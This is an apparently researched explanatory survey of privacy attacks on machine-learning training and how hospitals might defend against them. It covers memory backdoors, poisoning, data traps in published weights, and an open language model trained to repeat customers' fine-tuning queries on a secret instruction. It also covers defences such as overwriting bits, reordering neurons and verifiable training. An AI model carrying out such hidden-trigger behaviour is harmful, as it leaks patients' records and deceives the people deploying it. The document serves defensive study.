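In a text generator, the "label" can be a whole document. Researchers tested the memory backdoor on a 783-million-parameter version of the language model T5 while retraining it on new data. They paired each stolen text with a prompt made of a fixed phrase and a unique eight-character code, and these pairs made up 30% of the training data. The provider can later regenerate the codes and use them to retrieve each text with one query.

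In the attack on programming exercises, the model stored 10,000 of them, and another language model classified 96% of the recovered programs as functionally equivalent to the originals. The prompts contained no information about what each program should do, so the model can't have generated the programs by solving the exercises. Its performance on ordinary programming tasks fell slightly, from 31% to 28%.

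The attack did much worse on general questions and answers, although the paper calls both tests successful. With 5,000 stolen texts, only 27% of the outputs scored as nearly perfect for similarity in meaning, and only 37% met a loose standard. The model's capacity was probably not the problem, because the share of good copies was even lower with 1,000 texts. Neither test measured how many texts the model reproduced word for word, so it is unclear how well the attack would recover the exact details in the hospital's discharge letters.

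The researchers add that an attacker could get the same results by poisoning the training data, without access to the code. This works only if the attacker already has the texts, because each added example has to contain the text it is meant to leak. An attacker who has never seen the texts needs code that runs where they are stored, or some other way to make the model reveal them.

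## What if the attacker supplies only some data or the starting weights?

An attacker who can't get code into the hospital may still influence the training. A clinic that contributes to a shared dataset chooses which patient records it sends, and a company that publishes a base model chooses the weights the hospital starts from. Neither can copy records into the model as a malicious provider can, so they have to choose data or weights that make the hospital's own training reveal more about the training data than it otherwise would.

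### Turning a typical patient into an outlier

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few false records can make a model leak someone else's true record. Suppose the clinic knows Anna's details and wants to know whether the hospital trained on her record. Adding extra copies of the record wouldn't help, because the model would then be confident about Anna whether or not the hospital had it. The clinic wants Anna's true record to make as much difference as possible to the model's output.

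This is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record by a majority vote among, say, the five most similar training records. The attacker adds four copies of Anna's record, two with the right label and two with the wrong one, and a slightly altered fifth record with the wrong label. If the hospital's training data includes Anna's true record, the five closest records are exact copies and the right label wins by three to two. If it doesn't, the altered record is the fifth closest and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore find out with one query whether Anna's record was in the training data.

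Neural networks have no such clean tie-break, so Tramèr and colleagues added several copies of the target with the same wrong label. The model learns from these that Anna didn't need intensive care. Her true record contradicts the rest of the data, so training on it shifts the model's answer much more than it would without the copies.

The researchers tested this with the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10 models, each trained on about 25,000 pictures. Adding eight mislabelled copies of a picture, or 0.03% of the training set, raised the share of members found from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, models trained on one picture of a ship gave it its true label with 99.99% to 100% confidence, and models not trained on it did so with 99.98% to 100% confidence. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence in the true label was 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had also trained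 on the correctly labelled picture and 0% to 2.4% for those that hadn't, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the picture was a member.

Poisoning weakens the protection of typical records the most. Among the 5% of pictures that were hardest to identify, poisoning with four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. Among the easiest 5%, the attack found 73% of members without poisoning, and poisoning changed little. Poisoning also made shadow models almost unnecessary, because it allowed one confidence threshold to work for nearly every picture.

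The attacker needs Anna's record or something close to it. When the researchers used a similar-looking picture instead of the exact one, the share of members found fell by less than a factor of 1.6. But they did not try to hide the false records, and a hospital that checked for duplicates would notice eight identical patients with the wrong outcome.

An attacker who supplies half the training data can weaken the privacy of everyone else's records at once. Two hospitals might train a model together using secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that keeps each side's records hidden from the other. In a simulation of this case, the dishonest party gave all its pictures the same label, and the share of the other party's records that could be identified as training data rose from 9% to 16%. The cryptography doesn't prevent this, because the dishonest party follows the protocol and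 only lies about its data.

### Missing fields and secret numbers

Poisoning also helps with attribute inference, where an attack often reveals only patterns in the whole population. Tramèr and colleagues attacked models that predict income from census records and tried to infer each person's gender. They added mislabelled copies of the male and female versions of each person's record, so that only the true record would pull the model back towards the right answer for its version. With 16 copies, the true-positive rate rose from 1% to 30% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack did worse without poisoning than guessing gender from the person's other details alone, but it did better with four or more copies, so the model was leaking something about the individual records.

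For text, the researchers hid random six-digit numbers in Wikipedia articles, each after a 125-token passage, and trained small GPT-2 models on them. The attacker ranked all million possible numbers by how much more probability the target model gave them than shadow models did. Poisoning cut the median number of guesses needed from 9,018 to 230. For the full reduction, the attacker had to add 64 copies of the passage, each followed by zeros, and also choose the passage itself, for instance by designing a form that other people fill in. A six-digit number contains about 20 bits, of which the attack revealed an average of 7.4 without poisoning, 9.2 with the added copies, and 11.4 when the attacker also chose the passage.

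### Surrounding a secret with decoys

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan et al., 2026) reports much higher success rates with a related method. The attacker knows the words that come before a secret number, such as "SSN number for Alice is", but not the number itself. The attacker adds about 100 decoys, which have the same words followed by random numbers, and tries to make the model reject them. The victim's own training teaches the model the true number, which stands out because the alternatives are suppressed.

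In the strongest version, the attacker changes the loss function so that training lowers the loss on real records and raises it on decoys:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\text{real}} \mathcal{L} - \alpha \sum_{\text{decoys}} \mathcal{L},$$

where α sets the weight of the second goal. Someone who only contributes data can't do this. In the data-only version, the attacker therefore puts a short string of tokens in front of each decoy. The attacker chooses the string so that ordinary training on the decoy moves the weights in roughly the direction that would make the model unlearn it. Finding these strings takes a stand-in model with the same architecture as the target. In a third version, the attacker is one of ten participants in federated learning and alters only its own training.

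The researchers targeted 100 secrets at once in nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the share of secrets that each model had a more than 50% chance of outputting in a single attempt.

| Attacker's influence | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function and data | 0–1% | 99–100% |
| Data only | 0–1% | 54–100% |
| One of ten federated participants | 0–7% | 83–100% |

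In the data-only attack, the three Llama models leaked nearly every secret, while the smaller models leaked between 54% and 76%. The attack was weaker with too few or too many decoys. In a test with one secret, 50 decoys raised the secret's probability to only 9% and 100 raised it to 44%, but 500 or more weakened the attack again. Outside the federated tests, the models made 20 passes over the training data, which gave them many chances to memorise a number.

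### Do the decoys defeat differential privacy?

Al Mamun and colleagues also say that their attack gets around differential privacy. Private training stopped the model from printing the secret at every noise level they tried, so they looked for it in another way. They queried the model's loss on many candidate numbers and on slightly altered versions of each, and gave every candidate the score

$$\frac{\text{average loss of altered versions} - \text{loss of candidate}}{\text{loss of candidate}}.$$

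A memorised number should get a high score because its loss should be low and its neighbours' losses high. The table shows the results with poisoning. The third column gives the number of standard deviations between the secret's score and the decoys' average score.

| Privacy parameter ε | Validation loss | Secret's score | Rank of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100 |
| 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100 |
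| 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50 |
| Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5 |
| Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

The secret ranked first only when ε was infinite. In that setting, training added some noise, but far too little to guarantee any privacy, so these results can't contradict the differential privacy guarantee.

The result at ε = 10 needs a closer look. Differential privacy covers poisoned data too, because both of the datasets that it compares can contain the same decoys. If one record contains a random nine-digit number, the chance that an attacker's list of *m* guesses includes it is at most

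$$e^{\varepsilon} \times \frac{m}{10^{9}} + \delta.$$

For ε = 10 and 100 guesses, that is 0.22% plus δ. If the attack reliably placed the secret in the top 100 of a billion numbers, the guarantee would be false. But the attack did no better than chance, since the secret scored below the decoys' average. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about three quarters of the candidates scored higher, so the secret could be in the top 100 only if there were at most about 130 candidates.

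The test also covered just one secret in one small model, GPT-2 Small, and used the version of the attack that changes the loss function. It does show that a very small amount of noise gives no protection. In this test, the protection at ε = 10 also left the model far worse at predicting text than the one trained with almost no noise.

### From malicious servers to data traps

Outsiders may rarely be able to add records to a hospital's data. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers typically fine-tune models on strictly curated private data, so attackers have turned to the pretrained weights. The most powerful of these attacks developed from work on federated learning, where a malicious server can design the model it sends to participants.

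As the gradient attacks on federated learning showed, if only one record activates a unit in a linear layer, dividing the unit's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives that record exactly. A malicious server can make this happen for many records at once. In the method that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, describe, the server gives all the units in a layer the same weights but different biases. Each unit then responds only to records whose weighted sum exceeds its own threshold. Subtracting the gradients of one unit from those of its neighbour leaves only the records between their two thresholds. If there is just one such record, and the next layer treats both units alike, then

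$$x = \frac{\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L} - \nabla_{w_{i-1}}\mathcal{L}}{\nabla_{b_i}\mathcal{L} - \nabla_{b_{i-1}}\mathcal{L}}.$$

The publisher of a base model has a harder task because it never sees the gradients. At best, it sees the final weights after the hospital has trained for thousands of steps, and later records may have overwritten earlier ones by then. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) solves this problem with a "data trap", a unit that captures one record and then deactivates.

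The trap is a single unit with output $h = \max(0,\ w\cdot x + b)$. The publisher sets the bias $b$ so that only a small fraction of records activate it. That fraction has to be more than one record in the whole dataset, or the trap may never activate, and much less than one record per batch, or two records may activate it at once. For the hospital's 10,000 patients in batches of 64, the fraction has to be more than 0.01% and much less than 1.6%, so the publisher needs only a rough idea of the data to set $b$.

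Suppose Anna's record $\hat x$ activates the trap. With learning rate η, and with *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to *h*, the training step changes the parameters to

$$w' = w - \eta g\,\hat x, \qquad b' = b - \eta g.$$

The publisher knows the original values and can divide the change in *w* by the change in *b* to recover $\hat x$. For the next patient *x*, the sum inside the unit is now

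$$w\cdot x + b - \eta g\,(\hat x\cdot x + 1).$$

If every field lies between 0 and 1, the bracket is at least 1. A large positive *g* therefore makes the sum negative for every patient. The unit never fires again, so its gradient is zero and Anna's record stays in the weights until training ends.

### Why the trap usually closes

The trap works only if *g* is positive and large. The publisher makes it large by passing the trap's output through a very large weight *a*. The sign depends on the final layer, which the hospital adds itself and fills with random weights. If $v_i$ is the weight from the trap to class *i*, then

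$$g = a\sum_{i=1}^{C}(s_i - y_i)\,v_i,$$

where *C* is the number of classes, $s_i$ is the model's probability for class *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others.

When the trap fires, its signal outweighs all others, so the model puts nearly all its probability on the class *j* with the largest weight. If the true class is *k*, the sum reduces to $g \approx a(v_j - v_k)$, which is positive unless *j* and *k* are the same class. Because the weights are random, the two classes match with a probability of about 1/*C*. The trap therefore closes with a probability of about 1 − 1/*C*, which is 99.9% with 1,000 classes, 90% with ten, and 50% for the hospital's two-class model.

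A trap that fails to close keeps firing, and usually no readable record can be recovered from it. A publisher who releases a complete classifier, including the final layer, can avoid most of these failures by connecting each trap to a class that the records it captures are unlikely to belong to.

### What the traps caught

Feng and Tramèr first built traps into a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, using 64 of the 256 units in each layer. After the network had trained for 20 passes over 10,000 photographs, most of the recovered photographs were practically indistinguishable from the originals.

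Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, are harder to attack because they process each token separately. A simple trap would catch one word from each of many sentences. Feng and Tramèr therefore built groups of traps, with one trap for each position in a text, and made every trap in a group respond to the same average over all the tokens. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort questions by type and recovered sentences from it such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?", though some others ended in stray words. They also recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from a vision transformer.

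The traps took up part of each transformer and disturbed the rest. On one set of photographs, the model with traps was 82.6% accurate, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary one. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a publisher could make up for this by starting with a larger model. Traps that stay open can also ruin a transformer, so they used fewer traps than there were classes and reported only runs in which the model was not ruined. They tested standard gradient descent on all the weights and left LoRA for later work.

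Shi and colleagues have since brought the single-use idea back to federated learning, where participants often train only a small adapter. Many use the Adam optimiser, which bases each step on earlier gradients as well as the current one and so blends records together. In the researchers' attack, a malicious server gives each record its own unit in the adapter and ensures that training updates each unit at most once. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning texts, closely matching their meaning, from models with up to three billion parameters. It worked even though the server saw only the sum of the participants' updates.

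### Opening a trap with queries

A publisher that can only query the finished model can still use a trap to test membership. If the publisher already has Anna's record, it can build a unit that responds only to that record. Training then changes the weights connected to that unit only if the hospital has her record. The publisher queries the model with the record before and after training, and a clear change in the scores means her record was in the training data. Feng and Tramèr describe this as perfect membership inference.

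Recovering an unknown record takes more queries. The attacker sets every input value but one to zero and varies the remaining one until the trap switches on. The switching point is $-b/w_1$ for the first value, $-b/w_2$ for the second, and so on. These points reveal the trap's weights up to a constant factor, which is enough to recover the record. Feng and Tramèr recovered a CIFAR-10 picture from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries. A closed trap stays off for every normal picture, so the attacker must send values outside the normal range, such as negative brightness. A service that accepts only ordinary image files would block this attack.

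The membership trap is also relevant to how much protection private training gives. Private training limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise. The proof of its guarantee assumes the worst case, in which one record alone affects a particular weight and the attacker sees every training step. Real attackers usually see only the final model, so many people assumed actual leakage would be far below the proved limit and accepted large ε.

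A trap for one record creates nearly that worst case. Feng and Tramèr calculated the leakage for image classifiers with proved limits of ε between 1 and 8, and found it was 64% to 73% of the limit. They call this nearly tight, but ε is an exponent, so the percentages understate the gap. At the proved limit of 8, the true-positive rate could be about 3,000 times the false-positive rate, while the calculated leakage corresponds to a factor of about 320, which is still a serious leak. The guarantee holds, but a hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model shouldn't count on the real leakage being much smaller than ε allows.

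### Easier attacks through the starting weights

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that only infers membership, but it needs no special units and works through queries that return scores. The publisher collects records of interest and trains the base model to have an unusually high loss on them. If the hospital then fine-tunes the model on one of these records, the loss on that record drops sharply, while the loss on the others stays high. For language models, the researchers instead made the model memorise the target records first. Fine-tuning then strengthened memorisation of the targets that were in the new data and weakened memorisation of the rest.

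At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack raised the share of members found from 19% to 50% on ImageNet photographs, and accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed. For invented personal details in a language model's training text, the share rose from 5% to 87%, although each member appeared ten times. Other personal details that the attacker had not targeted also became easier to identify, and the attack found 66% of them. It found only 33% of members when the victim trained just a LoRA adapter, and 5% when the victim also stored the model at four-bit precision.

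Another attack, PreCurious, prepares the base model to overfit quickly and to take longer to finish training, so the model makes more passes over the private data. *Privacy in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this helps with both membership inference and extraction.

### Asking a model for its training questions

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed that the publisher of an open language model can later extract a customer's fine-tuning data through ordinary queries. Each example in the data pairs a user's query with the desired answer. If the hospital trains a model to write discharge letters, the query might contain Anna's medical notes.

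Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that starts with a given word, or by saying that no such query exists. After the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own data, the model still follows the instruction, but repeats the hospital's queries instead of the publisher's.

The attack depends on the model being trained to predict the queries as well as the answers, which is a common default in training software. A normal chatbot that has learned the queries will rarely produce them, because it is trained to answer them. The publisher's training makes the model output what it has learned about users' queries.

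The attack fully recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries when the attacker had to guess the opening words, and 94.9% when the attacker knew them all. Guessing was fairly easy because the 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the queries in one dataset and 96.4% in the other. But the researchers built their list of likely words partly from one of the datasets they attacked, so guessing may be somewhat harder in practice.

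The attacker also has to generate a large number of answers. The researchers generated 2,000 for each opening word, or 100,000 for 50 words, and many were inaccurate or invented. Some of the leak comes from ordinary memorisation. In one test, the same instruction extracted 9.1% of the queries from a model without the hidden training, compared with 39.6% from the model with it.

Random strings, such as access keys, are harder to extract through the starting weights. Li and colleagues argue that attacks relying on a known opening have almost no chance of finding them. Their own attack on these strings uses malicious code bundled with the model, so it works only if the victim runs that code.

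## Can hidden data be found or removed before a model is released?

Suppose the hospital has trained a classifier with an outside company's code, and someone has to approve the model before the hospital publishes the weights. The model has passed validation, but a model with patient records hidden in it would also pass. The approver can inspect the weights, change them to try to destroy any hidden data, or examine how the model was trained.

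### Overwriting the low-order bits

Data hidden in the low-order bits is the easiest to destroy. An attacker can use those bits only because the model works almost as well without them, so the hospital can overwrite them with little harm to the model. Song and colleagues suggest filling them with random noise.

Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, tested a version of this on four transformers with about 100 million parameters each. They hid malware in the lowest 19 bits of the 32-bit weights and then overwrote those bits with a pattern unrelated to the malware. Afterwards, an attacker read 50% of the hidden bits correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin, and the models' accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points. A cleverer attacker would do no better. If the new bits *G* are independent of the payload *P*, they carry no information about it,

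$$I(P;\,G) = 0,$$

and an error-correcting code has nothing to work with.

Methods that only disturb the bits are less thorough. The attacker still read about 55% of them correctly after fine-tuning and about 62% after random noise, compared with 50% from guessing. Repeating each bit three or five times didn't help the attacker in these tests, but a better error-correcting code might exploit the remaining advantage over guessing. Slight noise did ruin the pictures that Amit and colleagues stored in this way, so whether noise works may depend on the payload.

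The guarantee covers only the bits that the hospital overwrites. Song's newsgroup classifier kept its accuracy when 22 bits of each parameter held hidden data. If the hospital overwrote 19 of them, three bits in each of 2.6 million parameters would survive, or nearly a megabyte in total. The hospital should overwrite as many bits as its own model can spare, and do so in every layer, including the embedding layers and the final classifier, which GrayShield skips by default.

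### Looking for unusual weights

The approver can also compare the model's weights with those of a normal model. Song and colleagues found that the weights in a layer of a normally trained network form a bell curve around zero. The correlation method produces a very different shape. The sign method pushes the weights towards zero, but so does a common type of regulariser. The approver can recognise either method only if they know what this particular model's weights would normally look like.

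Newer attacks are designed to pass this check. Thellier and colleagues compressed scans into codes and used them as starting weights. They shaped the codes to match the average, spread, asymmetry and tails of ordinary starting weights. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, their models differed from clean ones by 0.01 to 0.06. For brain scans, the matching reduced the difference from 0.18 to 0.02.

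This measure assumes that the approver has a clean model trained under identical settings, but a hospital with such a model could publish that one instead. The researchers acknowledge the problem but argue that if even this comparison finds little, weaker checks will find less. That doesn't follow for every check, because the measure averages over layers and ignores the order of the weights. An audit of single layers, or of correlations between weights, might still find something.

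Kim and colleagues compared 30 clean networks with 30 that carried pictures hidden by GradLock, their attack that locks pixel values into the weights. They conclude that the two groups are hard to tell apart. But on one of the three datasets, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.106 in the networks with hidden pictures, about half the 0.214 in the clean ones. An approver with several clean models to compare would probably notice this difference.

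### Rounding, pruning and further training

Many organisations compress a model before they release it. Rounding to 8 bits limits each weight to 256 values, and rounding to 4 bits limits it to 16. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. In tests by Foundjem and colleagues, 8-bit rounding destroyed data hidden in the low-order bits about as well as overwriting those bits did, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. Rounding should be much less effective against the correlation and sign methods, because most weights keep their sign and an image stored in the weights stays recognisable when their values change slightly. Song and colleagues left that question to later work.

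Further training on the model's real task shifts all the weights, including those that hold data. Small steps may not shift them enough, while large ones can ruin the model. Thellier, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning*, took large steps only where they expected to find hidden data. Layer ℓ of a network with *L* layers gets the learning rate

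$$\eta_\ell = \eta_{\text{first}}\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{last}}}{\eta_{\text{first}}}\right)^{\frac{\ell-1}{L-1}},$$

which falls from 0.01 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. The main target was the Transpose attack, which runs a classifier backwards to draw stolen pictures and so depends on the early layers for the final drawing. The late layers matter more for the classification.

The table shows how well several treatments worked against networks that had memorised 1,000 pictures with Transpose, or 100 for the larger X-rays. AUC measures the model's performance on its medical task, and SSIM measures how closely the recovered pictures match the originals.

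| Treatment | Skin photographs: AUC | SSIM | Smaller chest X-rays: AUC | SSIM | Larger chest X-rays: AUC | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuning at a high rate throughout | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Noise, then fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
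| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Layer-wise fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.13 |

Layer-wise fine-tuning made the pictures unrecognisable on all three datasets. It lowered accuracy on the skin photographs from 72.7% to 70.5%. It raised the AUC on the X-rays, but only because Transpose had damaged those models. Even then, the larger X-ray model's AUC was 0.66, well below the 0.76 that a clean model scored in the researchers' later tests.

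All these networks were convolutional, and the layer-wise results may not carry over to transformers. Amit and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning removed Transpose from convolutional networks but not from the other types they tested. Thellier and colleagues also tried the treatments on compressed scans hidden in low-order bits. All of them worked, but this was an easy test because the encoding lost precision even in untreated models. On the larger X-rays, layer-wise fine-tuning also left the model performing poorly on its medical task. A hospital that tries any of these treatments needs training code it trusts, since the provider's code could put the data back.

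### Attacks that survive the cleaning

GradLock withstands several of these steps. Kim and colleagues zeroed the low-order bits of their models, rounded the weights to 8 bits, and pruned 30% of the parameters. They then trained the pruned model for another 20 passes. Zeroing made no visible difference to the recovered pictures. Pruning removed some of the colour, and the further training added visible noise, but the researchers could still recognise the faces.

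Their further training used a learning rate only a tenth of the lowest in the layer-wise method. But GradLock stores its pictures near the end of the network, where the layer-wise method makes its smallest changes. Kim and colleagues didn't test the layer-wise method against GradLock.

The 2025 paper on layer-wise fine-tuning ended by warning that attackers might store compressed pictures in the starting weights. A year later, the same four researchers built that attack and tested their own defence against it. For brain scans, the defence reduced the SSIM of the recovered slices only from 0.83 to 0.68. It also lowered the model's Dice score for outlining tumours from 0.74 to 0.71, and a clean model's score from 0.77 to 0.76. The pictures also survived when 40% of the weights were pruned and when the weights were rounded to 8 and even 4 bits, though their quality gradually fell.

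Much of this resilience comes from the noise in the decoder's training. Without the noise, the SSIM after layer-wise fine-tuning was 0.53. Thellier and colleagues did not test their attack against differentially private training.

### A detector for networks that run backwards

Amit and colleagues propose detecting Transpose by running the suspect network backwards. The approver feeds it random numbers and adjusts them over 300 steps to bring the output as close as possible to the average training picture. The output gets close only if the network has learned to produce such pictures. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the remaining error was 0.002 with the attack and 0.226 without it. The paper's instructions are to flag models that score above a threshold, but the infected models scored lower in its own measurements.

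The detector separated clean from infected networks perfectly for four of five models, and its AUC for the fifth was 0.95. The clean models' scores hardly varied between trials, which suggests that the trials reused the same few networks. The error rate on unfamiliar models may therefore be higher. The approver also needs software that can reverse any architecture. The method assumes that the network has memorised many pictures, and it can't find data hidden in other ways.

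### Leaks that leave no mark on the weights

None of these inspections reveals the capacity-abuse attack, because it changes only the training data. The usual training algorithm fits the weights to all the inputs, real and synthetic, so no particular weight or bit holds the payload. Song and colleagues saw no difference between the resulting weights and those of a normal model.

Treatments that preserve the model's behaviour also have difficulty removing this hidden data, because it is encoded in the model's answers. The hospital can overwrite low-order bits only because they hardly affect those answers. To find the data without the provider's key, the approver would have to guess the right synthetic inputs, which may be a few thousand out of an astronomical number of possible pictures.

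The evidence is in the data that the code fed to the model. A hospital that records every training input could find 10,000 black pictures with one bright pixel each. It would have to look at the inputs, because legitimate augmentation also increases their number.

### How hard can the search be?

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that inspection can always succeed. They trained one set of weights to form two networks. In their published order, the weights form an innocent network. A secret key generates a different order for each layer, which turns the same weights into a second network with a secret task. One ResNet50 trained this way scored 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on CIFAR-100, about the same as two separate networks.

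The inspector in their analysis knows the method and the secret task and has labelled examples of it, but lacks the key. The question is whether there is any order π of the weights for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\pi(x_i),\,y_i\big) < L,$$

where $h_\pi$ is the shuffled network and *L* is the highest loss that would count as doing the secret task. Guo and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone who has the right order can check it quickly, but there is no known method that finds it quickly in every case. Trying all of them is hopeless, since a single layer of ResNet50 can have about $10^{152{,}336}$ orders.

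The proof concerns the worst case and uses specially constructed linear models, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for a typical network. An inspector might guess the key instead of the order. Guo and colleagues suggest that the key could be a password short enough to remember, which would make guessing much easier.

Even a fast search could give the wrong answer. The researchers took a clean network trained only on CIFAR-100 and rearranged its weights to resemble a CIFAR-10 network. The rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10, while a network hidden in the same type of model scored 92.8%. An inspector who treated any score above 90% as evidence of a hidden network would flag clean models.

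Amit and colleagues point out that a network hidden this way needs the same input and output sizes as the public one, so a classifier couldn't hide a network that draws pictures. But it could hide a second classifier whose labels encode patient records, as in the capacity-abuse attack. The approver would then know neither the secret task nor the key.

### Reordering the neurons

Destroying a hidden network may be much easier than finding it. The neurons in a hidden layer can swap places without any effect on the model's answers, as long as each takes its incoming and outgoing weights with it. If $W_1$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and biases, σ its activation function, $W_2$ the next layer's weights and *P* a matrix that shuffles the neurons, then

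$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x + Pb) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b).$$

Reordering the weights scrambles the data for an attacker who reads them in a fixed order, and a key like Guo's no longer works. Kim et al. and Thellier et al. both name reordering as a possible defence against their own attacks, but neither group tested it. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that random reordering neutralised known hidden payloads in every parameter of a language model, with minimal effect on performance.

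The order of the neurons can also hide data. A layer with 1,024 interchangeable neurons has 1,024! possible orders, enough to encode about 8,770 bits, or one kilobyte, without changing the value of any weight. The hospital can erase this data too by randomly reordering the neurons.

An attacker who expects the neurons to be reordered could number them. Ten bits in each neuron's weights would be enough for a layer of 1,024, and the attacker could then sort the neurons back into order. Someone with a copy of the original model may also be able to recognise unnumbered neurons. *Find the Lady* (2023), a study of how to restore the order of shuffled neurons, found that neurons with the same function can still have consistently different parameters. However, a malicious provider never sees the original model, so it would need the numbers.

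Reordering a network's neurons does not stop capacity abuse, because the network's outputs stay the same. It probably does not stop Transpose either, because the reordering also cancels out when a simple network is run backwards, so the network produces the same images.

### Reading the training code

Amit and colleagues think the most effective approach is to analyse the training code before running it. Song and colleagues also advise data holders to demand the code and understand it. But several of the attacks look like ordinary regularisation or augmentation, and an attacker can deliberately make the code hard to read.

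In the GradLock study by Kim and colleagues, one of 30 final-year software students found the malicious code, which gives some idea of how often unprepared users notice. The students were taking an information security course, and all knew Python and had taken a basic course in artificial intelligence. The face-recognition task was their term project, marked mainly on the network's accuracy. The repository they received included a file of helper functions, and the malicious code was in a function that appeared to set the network's starting weights. The researchers recorded whether the students opened the file, spotted the problem and submitted the compromised model.

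According to the abstract, 93.3% of participants (28 of 30) failed to detect the malicious logic, but in the detailed results 29 missed it. Elsewhere, the paper gives 93.3% as the share who ran the code without examining it, although five students tried to inspect it. It also gives 93.3% as the share who submitted the compromised model, which is the most plausible reading. Whichever reading is right, the students weren't told to look for an attack, as a paid reviewer would know to do.

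A hospital has less code to review if it uses a public training program that many others have examined. Song and colleagues note that most work on secure training assumes a public, agreed algorithm, in which case their attacks succeed only if someone tricks users into running a different one. Foundjem and colleagues describe such a case from 2022, when a public package index distributed a malicious version of a component that the PyTorch library depends on. Still, if a model trains in a few hours, retraining it from scratch with trusted code is probably a better use of the approver's time than trying to clean the suspect weights.

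### Proving how a model was trained

When someone else runs the training, the hospital can't be sure that they used the agreed code. Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs that would let the trainer show the hospital that the computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The trainer first publishes short digests that fix the data and weights without disclosing them, and then proves that the agreed program produces those weights from that data.

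*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a system for language models. If the trainer substitutes a record that the policy doesn't allow, skips an update or changes a training setting, the proof fails except with negligible probability. The verifier learns the digests and whether the training followed the policy, but sees no records or gradients.

Proofs of this kind are still hard to produce at scale. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because it is long, often random, and made up of many interdependent steps. Some systems therefore prove each step and combine the results. Others let an auditor later ask for further facts about the data and weights that the trainer has fixed.

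The value of a proof depends on the statement it proves. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for large language models, guarantees among other things that the model achieves a stated loss on a set of public texts. A model with patient records hidden in it could achieve that loss too, and the proof would be valid. A proof that the agreed program ran would rule out a secret regulariser, but capacity abuse could still pass if the synthetic inputs were already in the dataset when the trainer committed to it. To prevent this, the policy would have to require, for example, that each record carry a signature from the hospital's own system.

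The hospital also needs to check the starting weights, because Thellier's attack hides the scans there and a proof that covered only the training steps would not reveal them. A digest fixes those weights but doesn't show that they are random. The hospital would have to generate them itself, or require the proof to show that they came from a random seed chosen after the trainer had fixed everything else.

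## Which defences hold against which attacker?

A hospital that trains a model with its own code and its own random starting weights avoids attacks by a malicious provider, but the model can still leak what ordinary training retains about a patient such as Anna. To reduce this risk, the hospital can limit what outsiders see, remove repeated data, try to delete records from the finished model, or train with differential privacy. Of these defences, only differential privacy sets a limit on leakage that holds whatever the attacker knows. The strength of that protection depends on ε, on what counts as one record, and on whether the training code can be trusted.

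### Limiting what outsiders see

The defences that are easiest to deploy restrict the attacker's access. A service can return labels without scores and cap the number of queries, and Salem and colleagues show how to write both restrictions into a privacy game. Hiding the scores stops attacks that read them directly, such as the attack that uses class scores as pixels. But label-only membership attacks do nearly as well as score-based ones, and capacity abuse needs only labels. A query cap makes both attacks harder but does not prevent them.

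An output filter on the text generator stops exact copies of training text, but a copy with one changed word may get through. A filter does not prevent membership attacks on the classifier, because the classifier's answers contain no training text.

Keeping the architecture secret helps even less, because shadow models with the wrong architecture work almost as well as those with the right one. An attacker may also discover the secret. Salem and colleagues point out that someone who copies a model through its query service gains white-box access, and that other attacks can recover the training settings.

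Publishing only part of the weights may not help either. When Balle and colleagues cut their reconstruction attack's input by 98%, giving it a single layer of a digit classifier, the recovered pictures were about as accurate as before. Secret randomness was a bigger obstacle. The attack needed the starting weights, and not knowing the order of the training batches made it harder at a high learning rate but made little difference at a low one.

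### Removing duplicates

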